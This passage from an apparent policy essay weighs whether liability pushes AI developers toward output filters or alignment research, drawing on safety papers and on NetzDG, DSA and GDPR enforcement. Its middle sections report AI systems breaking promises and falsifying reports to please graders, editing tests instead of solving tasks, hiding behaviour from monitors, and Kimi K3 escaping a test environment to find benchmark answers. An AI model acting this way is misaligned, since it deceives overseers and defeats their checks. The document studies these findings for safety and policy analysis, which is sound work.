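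Research can also create evidence against the company that pays for it. A study of why a model encourages self-harm may show that the model caused an injury and that the company knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating risks, and that strict liability would not fix this. In the example without a filter, the programme earned only $11 million more than it cost. If its findings raised the expected penalty by 6%, or $12 million, the developer would be $1 million better off without the programme.

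### Discoveries that rivals can use

A developer that discovers why models misbehave also helps any rivals that learn of the discovery. If ten developers of the same size each had an 80% filter, the programme would cost $25 million and save each of them $7.2 million, or $72 million in total. None of them would pay for it alone, and each would prefer that another did.

Weil accepts that liability doesn't solve this problem and suggests prizes, subsidies or government research. Endres, Rundshagen and Bertram (2008), in *Environmental Liability Law and Induced Technical Change*, found that such spillovers distort companies' incentives to develop cleaner technology. The distortion was smaller under negligence than under strict liability if the standard of care was close enough to the best level achievable in the circumstances. That counts somewhat against Weil's preference for strict liability,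 but a court would struggle to set such a standard for alignment because even experts don't know what more research would achieve.

A developer could keep its discovery secret, which would protect its investment but leave other companies' models as dangerous as before. Strict liability may encourage sharing more than negligence does. Endres and Friehe (2011) found that, for some kinds of technical progress, polluters have the right incentive to share cleaner technology under strict liability but too little incentive under negligence.

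Governments can also pay for part of the research. *It's All in the Mix!* (Endres, Friehe and Rundshagen, 2014) shows that combining a suitable research subsidy with either liability rule can produce the best outcome if everyone has complete information. In the example, a grant of just over $17.8 million would persuade a single developer to run the programme behind its filter.

### Research that pays late

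A filter starts to save money as soon as the developer switches it on, while research may take years. At a discount rate of 10%, a saving of $36 million three years from now is worth about $27 million today, so the research programme is only just worth funding even if no filter is available. If the saving takes four years to arrive, it is worth less than $25 million today, and the developer turns the programme down.

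Companies may also discount the future more heavily than society does. At a discount rate of 20%, the same saving in three years is worth only $21 million today. In a study of environmental liability, Endres, Bertram and Rundshagen (2007) found that a gap between private and social discount rates can change which liability rule best encourages cleaner technology.

Van der Merwe and colleagues note that penalties can be slow too, with several years or even decades between the filing of a claim and the final judgment. This delay doesn't remove the filter's advantage, because the developer has to prevent the incident to avoid the penalty, however late it would pay. Research that takes three years to succeed can't undo the incidents that happen in the meantime, most of which a filter would have stopped.

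On the other hand, a discovery may keep saving money for years. Suppose the programme takes three years and then saves an expected $7.2 million a year with the filter already in place. At a 10% discount rate, it would repay its $25 million cost after about seven years of savings. Developers replace their models far more often than that, so the programme would repay its cost only if the discovery also applies to later models.

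### When each hypothesis holds

Leaving delay aside, the programme pays under strict liability when

q × a × (1 − s) × P > C

where q is its chance of success, a is the share of incidents that a success would remove, s is the share that the filter already stops, P is the expected penalty before either measure, and C is the cost of the research. The table shows how far one feature of the example with the 80% filter would have to change, with everything else the same, before the programme became worth buying.

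| Feature | Research pays if |
|---|---|
| Share of penalised incidents the filter stops | Below about 31% |
| Expected penalty | Above about $694 million a year |
| Kinds of incident with the same cause | Four or more |
| Business lost through over-blocking | Above about $113 million a year |
| Similar developers sharing the cost | Four or more |

In this example, any one of these changes is enough for the hopeful hypothesis to hold, provided that courts make the developer pay for what its filter misses. Penalties, for instance, would only have to rise from 10% of the harm to about 35%, or $694 million. Smaller changes can also be enough in combination. If the penalty doubled and the filter stopped 60% of incidents instead of 80%, the programme would save $28.8 million.

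The sceptical hypothesis holds when penalties cover little of the harm and cheap filters stop most of the incidents that people can prove, or when courts accept a standard filter as reasonable care. Then a penalty adds little or nothing to alignment research. It reduces that research only if the company moves people or money from alignment to filters, which is most likely when skilled staff are scarce and the company has to respond quickly.

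## Does suppressing bad outputs leave the cause in place?

In the examples above, filters and research were separate purchases, and only research could remove the cause of an incident. Real safety methods are harder to classify this way. Some filters examine a model's internal workings, and some retraining changes little more than how an answer begins.

### How a filter decides

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built from two classifiers, which are AI models that sort text into permitted and forbidden. One reads the user's message, and the other reads the main model's answer as it is being written and can stop the answer partway. Anthropic's researchers wrote a "constitution" describing harmful and harmless kinds of content, then used it to generate training examples of both. When a new threat appears, they can edit the constitution and retrain the classifiers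 without changing the main model.

This filter refused 0.38% of real traffic, or about one request in 260, and added 23% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures and describes a successor that costs less to run. The successor reads the question and the answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. A first check, which uses little computing power, covers every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier that uses more. Because a false alarm at the first stage only sends the exchange to the second, the first check can be oversensitive without annoying users.

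The cheap check is a linear probe. For every token (a word or part of a word), the main model computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations. The probe turns them into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are weights the probe learns from examples, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe averages its readings over many tokens, so a single odd word doesn't trigger it. Running it takes almost no extra computation because the main model has to compute the activations anyway.

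The table compares the new system with the older design and with two intermediate versions.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
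| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues asked testers to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A weakness counted as serious if a single method produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely. None found a method that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the main testing programme, with substantial effort, found methods that worked on all eight for the two-stage system without a probe.

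The new system refuses about 0.05% of requests. That is almost nine-tenths less than the 0.38% that Anthropic first published, but only about a third less than the older design refused when the researchers ran it for this study. These figures include correct refusals, so they are an upper limit on the share of harmless requests blocked. At the new rate, a service with a billion requests a day would still refuse 500,000 of them. Scientists probably get more than their share of these refusals, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

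If the older filter still added 23% to computing costs, the new one would add less than 1%. A filter that cheap makes alignment research harder to justify as a way to avoid penalties. It also protects people now, whatever the main model's aims. If it recognises instructions for a weapon, it can block them whether the model produced them by mistake, in obedience to a user or because it had harmful aims.

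The probe works only because the model's activations already differ between harmful and harmless exchanges. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this internal signal becomes clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. So a model may give a dangerous answer even when its activations contain information about the danger, because that information doesn't sufficiently affect what it writes. A probe compensates for this from outside, without changing the model.

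### How deep refusal training goes

Developers who train a model to refuse are trying to make the model itself act on that information. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined how far into a reply this training has an effect. They tested small versions of two freely available models, Meta's Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, on 330 harmful requests. The safety-trained Llama-2 began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

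The researchers then tested the base versions, which had learned to predict text but had received no safety training. Base Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue. For Gemma, the same opening reduced the figure from 85.4% to 1.0%. The rates fell even though nobody had given these models better aims. The models had learned that, in ordinary writing, people who begin by declining a request rarely go on to fulfil it. Training that changes only a model's opening words can therefore make it look safe in tests.

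To see whether real safety training works this way, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and base versions token by token along the same harmful answers. At each position, both versions assign a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ:

D = Σ p(w) × log(p(w)/q(w))

Here p(w) is the probability the trained version gives token w, q(w) is the base version's probability, and the sum covers all possible tokens. If training changed nothing at that position, D is zero. In both models D was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

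The training methods explain this fairly well. People who write sample refusals refuse from the first word, because it would be strange to start helping with a crime and then stop. In the later stage of training, the model writes its own replies and receives scores for them. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful text that would receive a low score, so the scoring does little to change how it would continue if it began to comply.

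This fault can be fixed. Qi and colleagues extended the effect further into the reply by adding training examples that start as harmful answers and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested training in stages on three models and measured how strongly it suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Total suppression was about three times as strong as with standard training on pairs of better and worse answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of older methods has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

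In these studies, depth means how far into a reply the model keeps resisting. A model that resists giving a dangerous answer throughout the reply is safer than one that resists only at the start, but it may still flatter, mislead or cheat in situations that the refusal training never covered.

### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

A model can also do the right thing because it has learned something its developers never intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them.

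Their own study concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

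To separate the two, the researchers, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what the models treated as true about the grader. They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and manuals, and trained two copies of each model on opposite versions. In one version the grader preferred a certain behaviour and OpenAI's leaders preferred its opposite. The other version swapped their preferences. The researchers then calculated

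R(grader wants it, leaders don't) − R(leaders want it, grader doesn't)

where R is how often a copy shows the behaviour. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. As a check, they applied the method to models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders, and it identified the right one in most tests.

They then tested four copies of OpenAI's o3 model, saved from early to late in a training run without safety training. The first tests concerned trivial points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU law. Early and late copies differed little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so the later ones were not just responding more strongly to any document.

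Another test examined honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its coding task.

| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

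In the first condition, the documents also said that OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty, so the late copy went against its developers' stated wishes when it broke promises. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when the model had to decide whether to falsify a report.

The late copy had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87% is not an increase. Documents in which the grader rewarded honesty cut the rate by roughly nine-tenths. Rewarding good behaviour can therefore work very well on such a model while it expects a grader to check. But the model may behave differently when it expects no check, or expects the grader to reward something else.

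When a model produces a harmful output, the developer can train against that specific behaviour. A model that has learned to satisfy graders might drop the behaviour but keep the wider tendency behind it, and the developer's tests would show success whether or not that tendency had changed. Training a model against a monitor can also teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

The o3 experiment did not test whether penalising bad outputs causes this problem, since the training run rewarded success at tasks and contained no safety training. Højmark and colleagues expect that safety training could teach a grader-pleasing model what graders check for without changing its preferences. In the one earlier experiment they cite in support, alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Their own results come from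 a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks.

### Retraining that goes further

OpenAI's work on "safe-completions" suggests that retraining doesn't have to be as narrow as a refusal. A model trained to refuse has to guess from the request whether the user means harm. In biology or computer security, a student and an attacker may ask the same thing, so the model will either turn away the student or help the attacker. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, instead trained models on the quality of the answer. During reinforcement learning, each answer received the reward

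r = h × s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how safe it is, both between 0 and 1. As an invented example, a detailed and dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. General advice that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, so the model learns to prefer it.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one by each method, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the others, although it was slightly less safe on openly malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious requests were more useful, by more than one point on a four-point scale, because they offered warnings and alternatives.

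OpenAI also used the method in GPT-5, which scored higher on safety than the refusal-trained o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the method may account for only part of the difference. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers were rated moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

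Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's safety rules broadly agreed with these findings. In the comparison of otherwise identical models, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that likewise aims for safe and informative answers.

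This is still behavioural retraining, because a grader scores the answers and a model that had learned only to please graders could do well. But it changes more than the opening words of an answer. The model has to work out which parts of an answer could do harm, and that skill should also help with requests that weren't in the training.

Narrow training can also have much wider effects than developers intend. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks scored only by automatic tests, and the model learned to edit the tests instead of solving the tasks. Højmark and colleagues then gave it their documents on coding style, which never mentioned editing tests. On one style choice, the model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same kind of training increased the shift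 in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 only from 2 points to 15.

Narrow training sometimes makes a model behave badly on unrelated requests, which researchers call "emergent misalignment." Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which training on open cheating had this effect. Developers can partly prevent it by telling the model during training that the cheating is allowed, so that cheating no longer goes against their wishes, but this doesn't always work.

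Good habits may spread in the same way as bad ones. There is a hint of this in the o3 study, where both sets of documents about honesty reduced promise-breaking in the early copy, including the set in which the grader rewarded finished tasks. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty and keeping promises made the model more honest in general. If so, retraining a model after one lawsuit might improve its behaviour well beyond that incident. It might also make its behaviour worse elsewhere, so the developer would need to test for both.

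### Removing dangerous training data

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Unlike a filter, this changes the model itself, but it only limits what the model knows, while alignment research tries to change what the model tends to do with its knowledge.

In October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and reinforcement-learning tasks while keeping general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model scored 81% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the cuts.

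The share of tasks that the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Without the cuts, the new model would have solved 90.5%, a gain of about 57 percentage points, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain.

There are two likely reasons why they didn't do more. First, finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, so a model that gets better at coding also gets better at hacking. Second, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and leaving material out of that later training would not by itself erase what K3 had already learned.

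Even a partial reduction is valuable for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because keeping a model from learning a skill doesn't depend on safeguards. As AsiaOne points out, a developer that has released the weights has less power to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards, for example, did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks when British and American government institutes tested it, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

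K3 also shows the limits of the approach. Constantin reports that it escaped from a closed test environment in August 2026 to find a benchmark's answers online. Knowing less about hacking might make such an escape harder, but it wouldn't make the model less inclined to cheat.

### Which harms can filters reach?

Filters work best when the harm is visible in the text, easy to define and rare in normal use. Instructions for making a weapon meet all three conditions because they are dangerous no matter who receives them, experts can describe them in advance, and most people never ask for them.

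The rarity of a harm matters because filters also refuse harmless requests. Suppose 100 out of 10 million requests seek help with a weapon, and a filter refuses 0.05% of all requests, or 5,000. Even if it catches all 100, 49 out of every 50 refusals are mistakes. That is probably acceptable if it stops a chemical attack. It would be much harder to accept for flattery, which is so common and so vaguely defined that a filter would either interrupt a large share of ordinary conversations or miss most of the flattery.

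A filter also can't detect a harm that depends on facts it doesn't have. In the design-defect case described earlier, a classifier wouldn't flag ChatGPT's alleged assurances to Joshua about human help unless someone had supplied the fact that no human review system existed. A developer can add that fact once it knows about the problem, but by then the harm has happened.

Similar limits apply to agents and to dishonesty. A classifier that reads a whole exchange could detect a broken promise if trained to do so. It is much less likely to detect that a model behaves well only when it expects a check, because each reply the classifier reads may be good.

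Filters also work poorly on false statements about real people, because they can't reliably distinguish a new false accusation from a true one. Changing the model can help more. On Moonshot's own stress test, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% with Kimi K3 to 8.3% with K3.1 Pro.

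## What did fines for illegal posts change at online platforms?

Social networks have faced the threat of large fines over harmful content for years longer than AI developers, and the two can respond in similar ways. A network can delete a hateful post after a complaint, or change the recommendation system and other features that brought the post a large audience.

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) is the most useful case. From January 2018 it exposed large networks to fines of up to €50 million, and economists have measured what happened to hate speech afterwards.

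### What the German law required

NetzDG applied to networks with more than two million registered users in Germany, including Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X). *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) explains that each network had to give users a permanent way to report illegal posts. It had to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and decide on less obvious ones within seven days. It also had to publish a report on complaints and deletions every six months. It did not have to search for illegal posts that nobody had reported.

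The government could not fine a network for a single wrong decision. Lawmakers feared that networks would otherwise delete anything doubtful, so they reserved fines for faulty reports and for complaint systems that failed systematically. By September 2021 only one fine had taken legal effect, a €5 million penalty on Facebook for an inaccurate report. (The law's text also gives €5 million as the maximum, but German law multiplies that by ten for companies.)

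Leaving one more hateful post online therefore added almost nothing to a network's expected penalty. If networks changed their behaviour anyway, it may have been because they feared the €50 million maximum or the publicity a fine would bring. The new complaint procedure may also have had its own effect by drawing moderators' attention to posts they would otherwise have missed. Studies of NetzDG measure these effects together, so we can't tell from them how much the fines contributed.

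### What happened to hate speech

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, collected every tweet that contained the word "refugee". Google software gave each tweet a toxicity score, which is roughly the share of people who would find it offensive or disrespectful. The economists then compared users who had posted toxic tweets before the law with users who had not:

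effect = change among toxic users − change among other users

Suppose the average score fell from 0.40 to 0.30 among toxic users and from 0.15 to 0.13 among everyone else. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the second fall from the first, which gives an estimated effect of a 0.08 fall, or 20% of the toxic users' starting score. The subtraction removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a quieter month for news about refugees.

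In the real data, toxicity fell by 19% among the quarter of users who had been most toxic before the law. Among followers of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, it fell by about 5%. Toxic users also wrote less about rape and terrorism and made fewer comparisons with the Nazis.

Some of the 19% may not be due to the law, because people who were unusually toxic in one period tend to be milder in the next. This affects the figure for AfD followers less, since the economists didn't choose them for their toxic tweets. That figure is probably more reliable, although AfD followers were also less toxic to begin with and so had less room to improve.

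Andres and Slivko instead compared Twitter followers of the AfD with followers of Austria's Freedom Party, a similar party in a country where NetzDG did not apply. Their sample was 1,337 users whose location they could establish. Twitter's own rules covered both countries, so a change in those rules should not distort the result.

In the study, tweets about migration became less hateful in Germany than elsewhere, by 6% to 10% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much tweets normally vary). The number of original hateful tweets fell by 10%, or about one tweet per user every two months. Because other users retweeted each hateful tweet four times on average, one fewer original meant five fewer hateful tweets in circulation. The true effect may be larger, since the law also seems to have affected some users outside Germany, which would shrink the measured difference between Germany and elsewhere.

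The two studies disagree about whether the improvement spread beyond the topics that had prompted the law. Andres and Slivko found no change in tweets on other topics, while Jiménez Durán and colleagues found a similar fall in toxicity across all tweets. The comparison with Austria seems better at separating the law's effect from other changes at Twitter, but it covers far fewer people.

Neither study shows how much of the fall came from deletion alone. Jiménez Durán and colleagues had access only to tweets that Twitter had not removed. If someone writes ten tweets and Twitter deletes the two hateful ones, the remaining eight are less hateful on average, even if the law did not change what the person wrote. Other users may have toned down their posts to avoid deletion, or moved them to a smaller network that the law did not cover.

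### Fewer attacks, but no change in attitudes

Jiménez Durán and colleagues also looked for offline effects. They used records of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents in Germany between 2016 and 2020 to compare towns with many AfD followers on Facebook to towns with few. The law reduced incidents by 1% for every additional standard deviation of AfD followers per head. Before the law, incidents had followed similar trends in both kinds of town, which makes it more likely that the law caused the difference.

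The economists read the description of each incident to count the attackers. The law's effect was twice as large for attacks by groups as for attacks by one person, which suggests that it made violence harder to organise online.

A separate test compared Germany with a weighted mix of 21 other countries that had matched its hate-crime figures before the law. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than this comparison predicted. That estimate is less secure than the comparison between towns, because anything else that changed only in Germany around 2018 could have contributed.

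In a long-running German survey of the same people, attitudes towards refugees did not improve among active social media users compared with people who did not use social media. The same was true of AfD supporters. NetzDG therefore appears to have prevented some attacks without reducing the hostility behind them. An output filter works in much the same way, and 250 fewer hate crimes a year would be a very good result for one.

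The law may even have made the networks more popular. Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared networks that NetzDG covered with similar ones that it did not, in Germany and other Western countries. They estimate that the law increased unique users on the affected networks by 8.1%, perhaps because hate speech had been driving people away.

Moderation attracts users, but networks still needed a law to make them do more of it, partly because human moderators are expensive and toxic posts hold people's attention. Jiménez Durán and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who saw less toxic content became less likely to post it themselves, but also less active on social media by several measures. A network that sells advertising could therefore gain users by moderating more but earn less from each of them.

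### Did the networks delete too much?

Critics of NetzDG expected over-blocking of lawful posts, and two well-known pieces of evidence about it seem to contradict each other.

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, examined deleted comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden in 2024 and judged between 87.5% and 99.7% of them lawful, depending on the country and platform. CEPS, a research institute in Brussels, reviewed the networks' own reports from the first months of NetzDG and saw no rush to delete posts. Facebook had removed 21.2% of the posts that users reported under the law, and Twitter had removed 10.8%.

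Both figures can be right because they measure different things. CEPS's figure is the share of reported posts that a network removed. The Future of Free Speech's figure is the share of deleted comments that were lawful, regardless of who deleted them or why. The owner of a page, such as a newspaper, may have deleted a comment for being rude or off-topic, or the network may have deleted it under its own rules, which ban much that the law allows.

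Suppose users report 1,000 comments under NetzDG and the network removes 212, all illegal. Page owners and moderators applying house rules delete another 2,788, all lawful. About 93% of the 3,000 deleted comments would then be lawful, even though the network had made no mistakes under NetzDG.

A low removal rate doesn't rule out over-blocking either. If only 50 of the 1,000 reported comments had been illegal, at least 162 of the 212 removals (76%) would have been mistakes. To measure over-blocking, somebody would have to check whether the posts that networks removed because of NetzDG were illegal. The German government reviewed the law in 2020 and judged it favourably, but according to Andres and Slivko, it lacked the data to assess the quality of the networks' decisions.

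The think tank's figures are also weak evidence against NetzDG in particular. In France and Sweden, where the law did not apply, at least 87.5% of deleted comments were lawful too, so networks evidently delete a lot of lawful material even without the threat of a German fine.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no sign that Twitter users talked more about censorship or avoided controversial political subjects after the law. That is mildly reassuring, but the data would not include people who had left Twitter in protest. The economists say a full assessment would have to include any loss of free speech, which is harder to measure than hate crime.

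The decision not to fine networks for individual mistakes probably limited the deletion of legal posts, because a network that risked a €50 million fine for every illegal post it missed would have had a much stronger reason to delete anything doubtful. But the decision also weakened the pressure to remove illegal posts.

### Did the networks change how hate spreads?

The legal scholar Rachel Griffin has criticised NetzDG for addressing only the decision to remove a post, and not the design choices that help hate to spread. By the time a moderator sees a hateful post, a recommendation system has already decided whom to show it to, and other users may have shared it.

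A network that recommends a clearly illegal post to a million people still meets the deadline if it deletes the post 20 hours after a complaint. A network that shows such a post to 50 people but takes two days to delete it misses the deadline, though it has done far less to spread its post.

The two economic studies didn't measure whether networks changed their recommendation systems, so they don't show that networks only removed posts. But NetzDG gave networks little reason to do more. Deleting reported posts was enough to comply, and recommending toxic posts less would reduce advertising revenue if those posts keep people active.

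Relying on complaints could even discourage networks from changing their design. Andres and Slivko point out that people are unlikely to report a hateful post that circulates only among readers who agree with it. A recommendation system that sent such posts to sympathetic readers would therefore produce fewer complaints than one that showed them more widely. Neither study contains evidence that a network did this on purpose.

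### Fines under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has since largely replaced NetzDG. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their own services create, with fines of up to 6% of annual turnover. In principle, this addresses Griffin's criticism, since those risks include recommendation systems that spread illegal material.

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, had imposed three fines by July 2026, according to *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026).

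| Platform | Date | Fine | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2025 | €120m | Misleading blue checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and too little data for researchers |
| Temu | May 2026 | €200m | Inadequate assessment of the risk from illegal products |
| AliExpress | July 2026 | €550m | Failure to assess and reduce the risk from illegal products |

These fines give some idea of how deeply companies respond when a regulator penalises their systems. None of them was for hateful posts, so they can't show whether the DSA works better than NetzDG against hate speech.

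On Twitter, a blue checkmark used to mean that the company had confirmed who owned an account. After Twitter became X, anyone could buy a checkmark that looked the same. The Commission found that this deceived users and exposed them to scams and impersonation (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X has since changed the checkmark's description from "verified" to "premium", according to *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (BSS, 2026).

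Samyn and Rossetti (2026) argue in *Renting credibility*, written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, that clearer labels are not enough and that X should also change how its algorithm treats accounts with a checkmark. A new label is a shallow fix because it may warn a careful reader but doesn't change how the algorithm treats a scammer who has paid for the badge.

X's other commitments may achieve more. It agreed to make its advertising archive easier to search, give eligible researchers free access to public data, and stop using its terms of service to forbid them from collecting such data automatically. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X has six months to do this and must then submit an independent audit. These changes don't directly affect what X recommends, but they could help outsiders find out what the recommendation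 system does, which a regulator would need to know before it could penalise the system itself.

The Board for Digital Services, an EU body that advises the Commission, also criticized the plan. It considered the proposed changes partly adequate but found the audit arrangements, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway after clarifying several points.

X is still trying to overturn the fine. The US government has joined its case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*, and President Trump has called the penalty censorship. If other companies conclude that political pressure can reverse a fine, their expected penalties fall even though the law stays the same.

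The case of Temu, an online marketplace, comes closer to testing whether a fine can change a recommendation system. The Commission objected to Temu's 2024 risk assessment, according to *The Commission takes the lead*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Temu had relied on general information about e-commerce and had not properly examined its own service, including whether its recommendations promoted illegal products, according to Sarah K (2026), *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, published by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate.

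In October 2026 the Commission accepted a plan in which Temu promised to investigate whether its recommendations spread illegal goods. Temu also promised to study how sellers use its features to promote such goods, and to use reliable metrics to check whether its measures reduce the risk. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment. A company that follows such a plan has to look for a cause, which NetzDG never required. But Temu could find that its recommendations spread illegal goods and respond by adding another filter instead of changing the recommendations.

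The Commission announced a second preliminary finding against Temu in November, this time over its measures to reduce the risk. According to *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%* (Rijo, 2026), Temu sanctioned individual shops rather than the traders behind them, so a trader with several shops could lose one and keep selling from the others. Closing one shop is similar to blocking one harmful sentence when the model can produce many more. The finding came about three weeks after the Commission accepted the plan, too soon to show whether it works.

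AliExpress received the largest fine for the longest list of failures. Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*, reports that the company judged its moderation by a single metric that made the results look better than they were. Its own tests showed that unsafe toys, counterfeit clothing and dangerous cosmetics stayed on sale for weeks after someone flagged them. Its recommendation and advertising systems also promoted illegal products to shoppers.

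The Commission ordered AliExpress to act, but the company called the decision disproportionate and plans to appeal, according to *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (Oelofse, 2026). The fine would come to less than €3 for each of the 193 million Europeans who used AliExpress in 2025. AliExpress's choice of metric is also a warning for AI regulation, because a developer that chooses its own safety test can pick one that its model already passes.

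The most direct challenge to platform design has not yet led to a fine. Sarah K describes the Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, which concern infinite scrolling, autoplaying videos, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. These features earn the companies money, so changing them would cost much more than renaming a badge. If the Commission fines the companies for them, the companies' responses will be better evidence on deep fixes than anything from NetzDG.

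### How far the comparison with AI goes

A social network can't retrain its users and may have few ways to make them less hostile, so the lack of any change in attitudes after NetzDG doesn't show that the networks chose a superficial response. An AI developer builds the system that produces the harmful outputs and can at least try to change what causes them, so a penalty might lead it to do more about the cause than a network could.

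A platform's recommendation system is a better parallel to an AI model than its users are. The company builds the system and chooses its objective, and the system can spread harmful material because that material holds attention. Networks could have changed these systems in response to NetzDG, but the law gave them an incentive to delete posts instead. This somewhat supports the sceptical hypothesis, though a study of the recommendation systems themselves would be stronger evidence.

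Deleting people's posts may also discourage them from writing more, which could explain some of the fall in hate speech after NetzDG. Filtering a model's outputs would not, on its own, change what the model generates.

Complaints are also likely to work less well for chatbots. On a public network, a stranger or the target of an insult can report a post. A conversation with a chatbot usually has only one reader, who may be pleased with a harmful answer. A law that relied on complaints might catch a false accusation once the person accused saw it, but it would probably miss a chatbot that encouraged a user's delusions, because the user is best placed to complain and would believe the chatbot.

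## What did data protection fines change inside companies?

Penalties under data protection law are a closer parallel to penalties on AI developers than those under NetzDG, which penalised social networks for how they handled other people's posts. A data protection violation is usually caused by something the company built itself and can fix, such as a default setting, an advertising system or a badly protected server.

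The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data. It must also tell people what it does with their data, keep the data secure and report serious breaches to a regulator. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or half that for some violations. Regulators can also order a company to change or stop its use of personal data, and individuals can sue for compensation.

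Each country has its own regulator, but under the "one-stop-shop" rule, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU base leads its cross-border cases. For many large American technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

### Fines imposed and fines paid

European regulators had imposed €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by January 2026, about €1.2 billion of it in the latest year, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Nine of the ten largest fines were against big technology companies. The table shows five of the largest, including one from September 2026.

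| Company | Year | Fine | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2023 | €1.2bn | Sending data to the US | Under appeal |
| Amazon | 2021 | €746m | Targeted advertising | Annulled in March 2026 |
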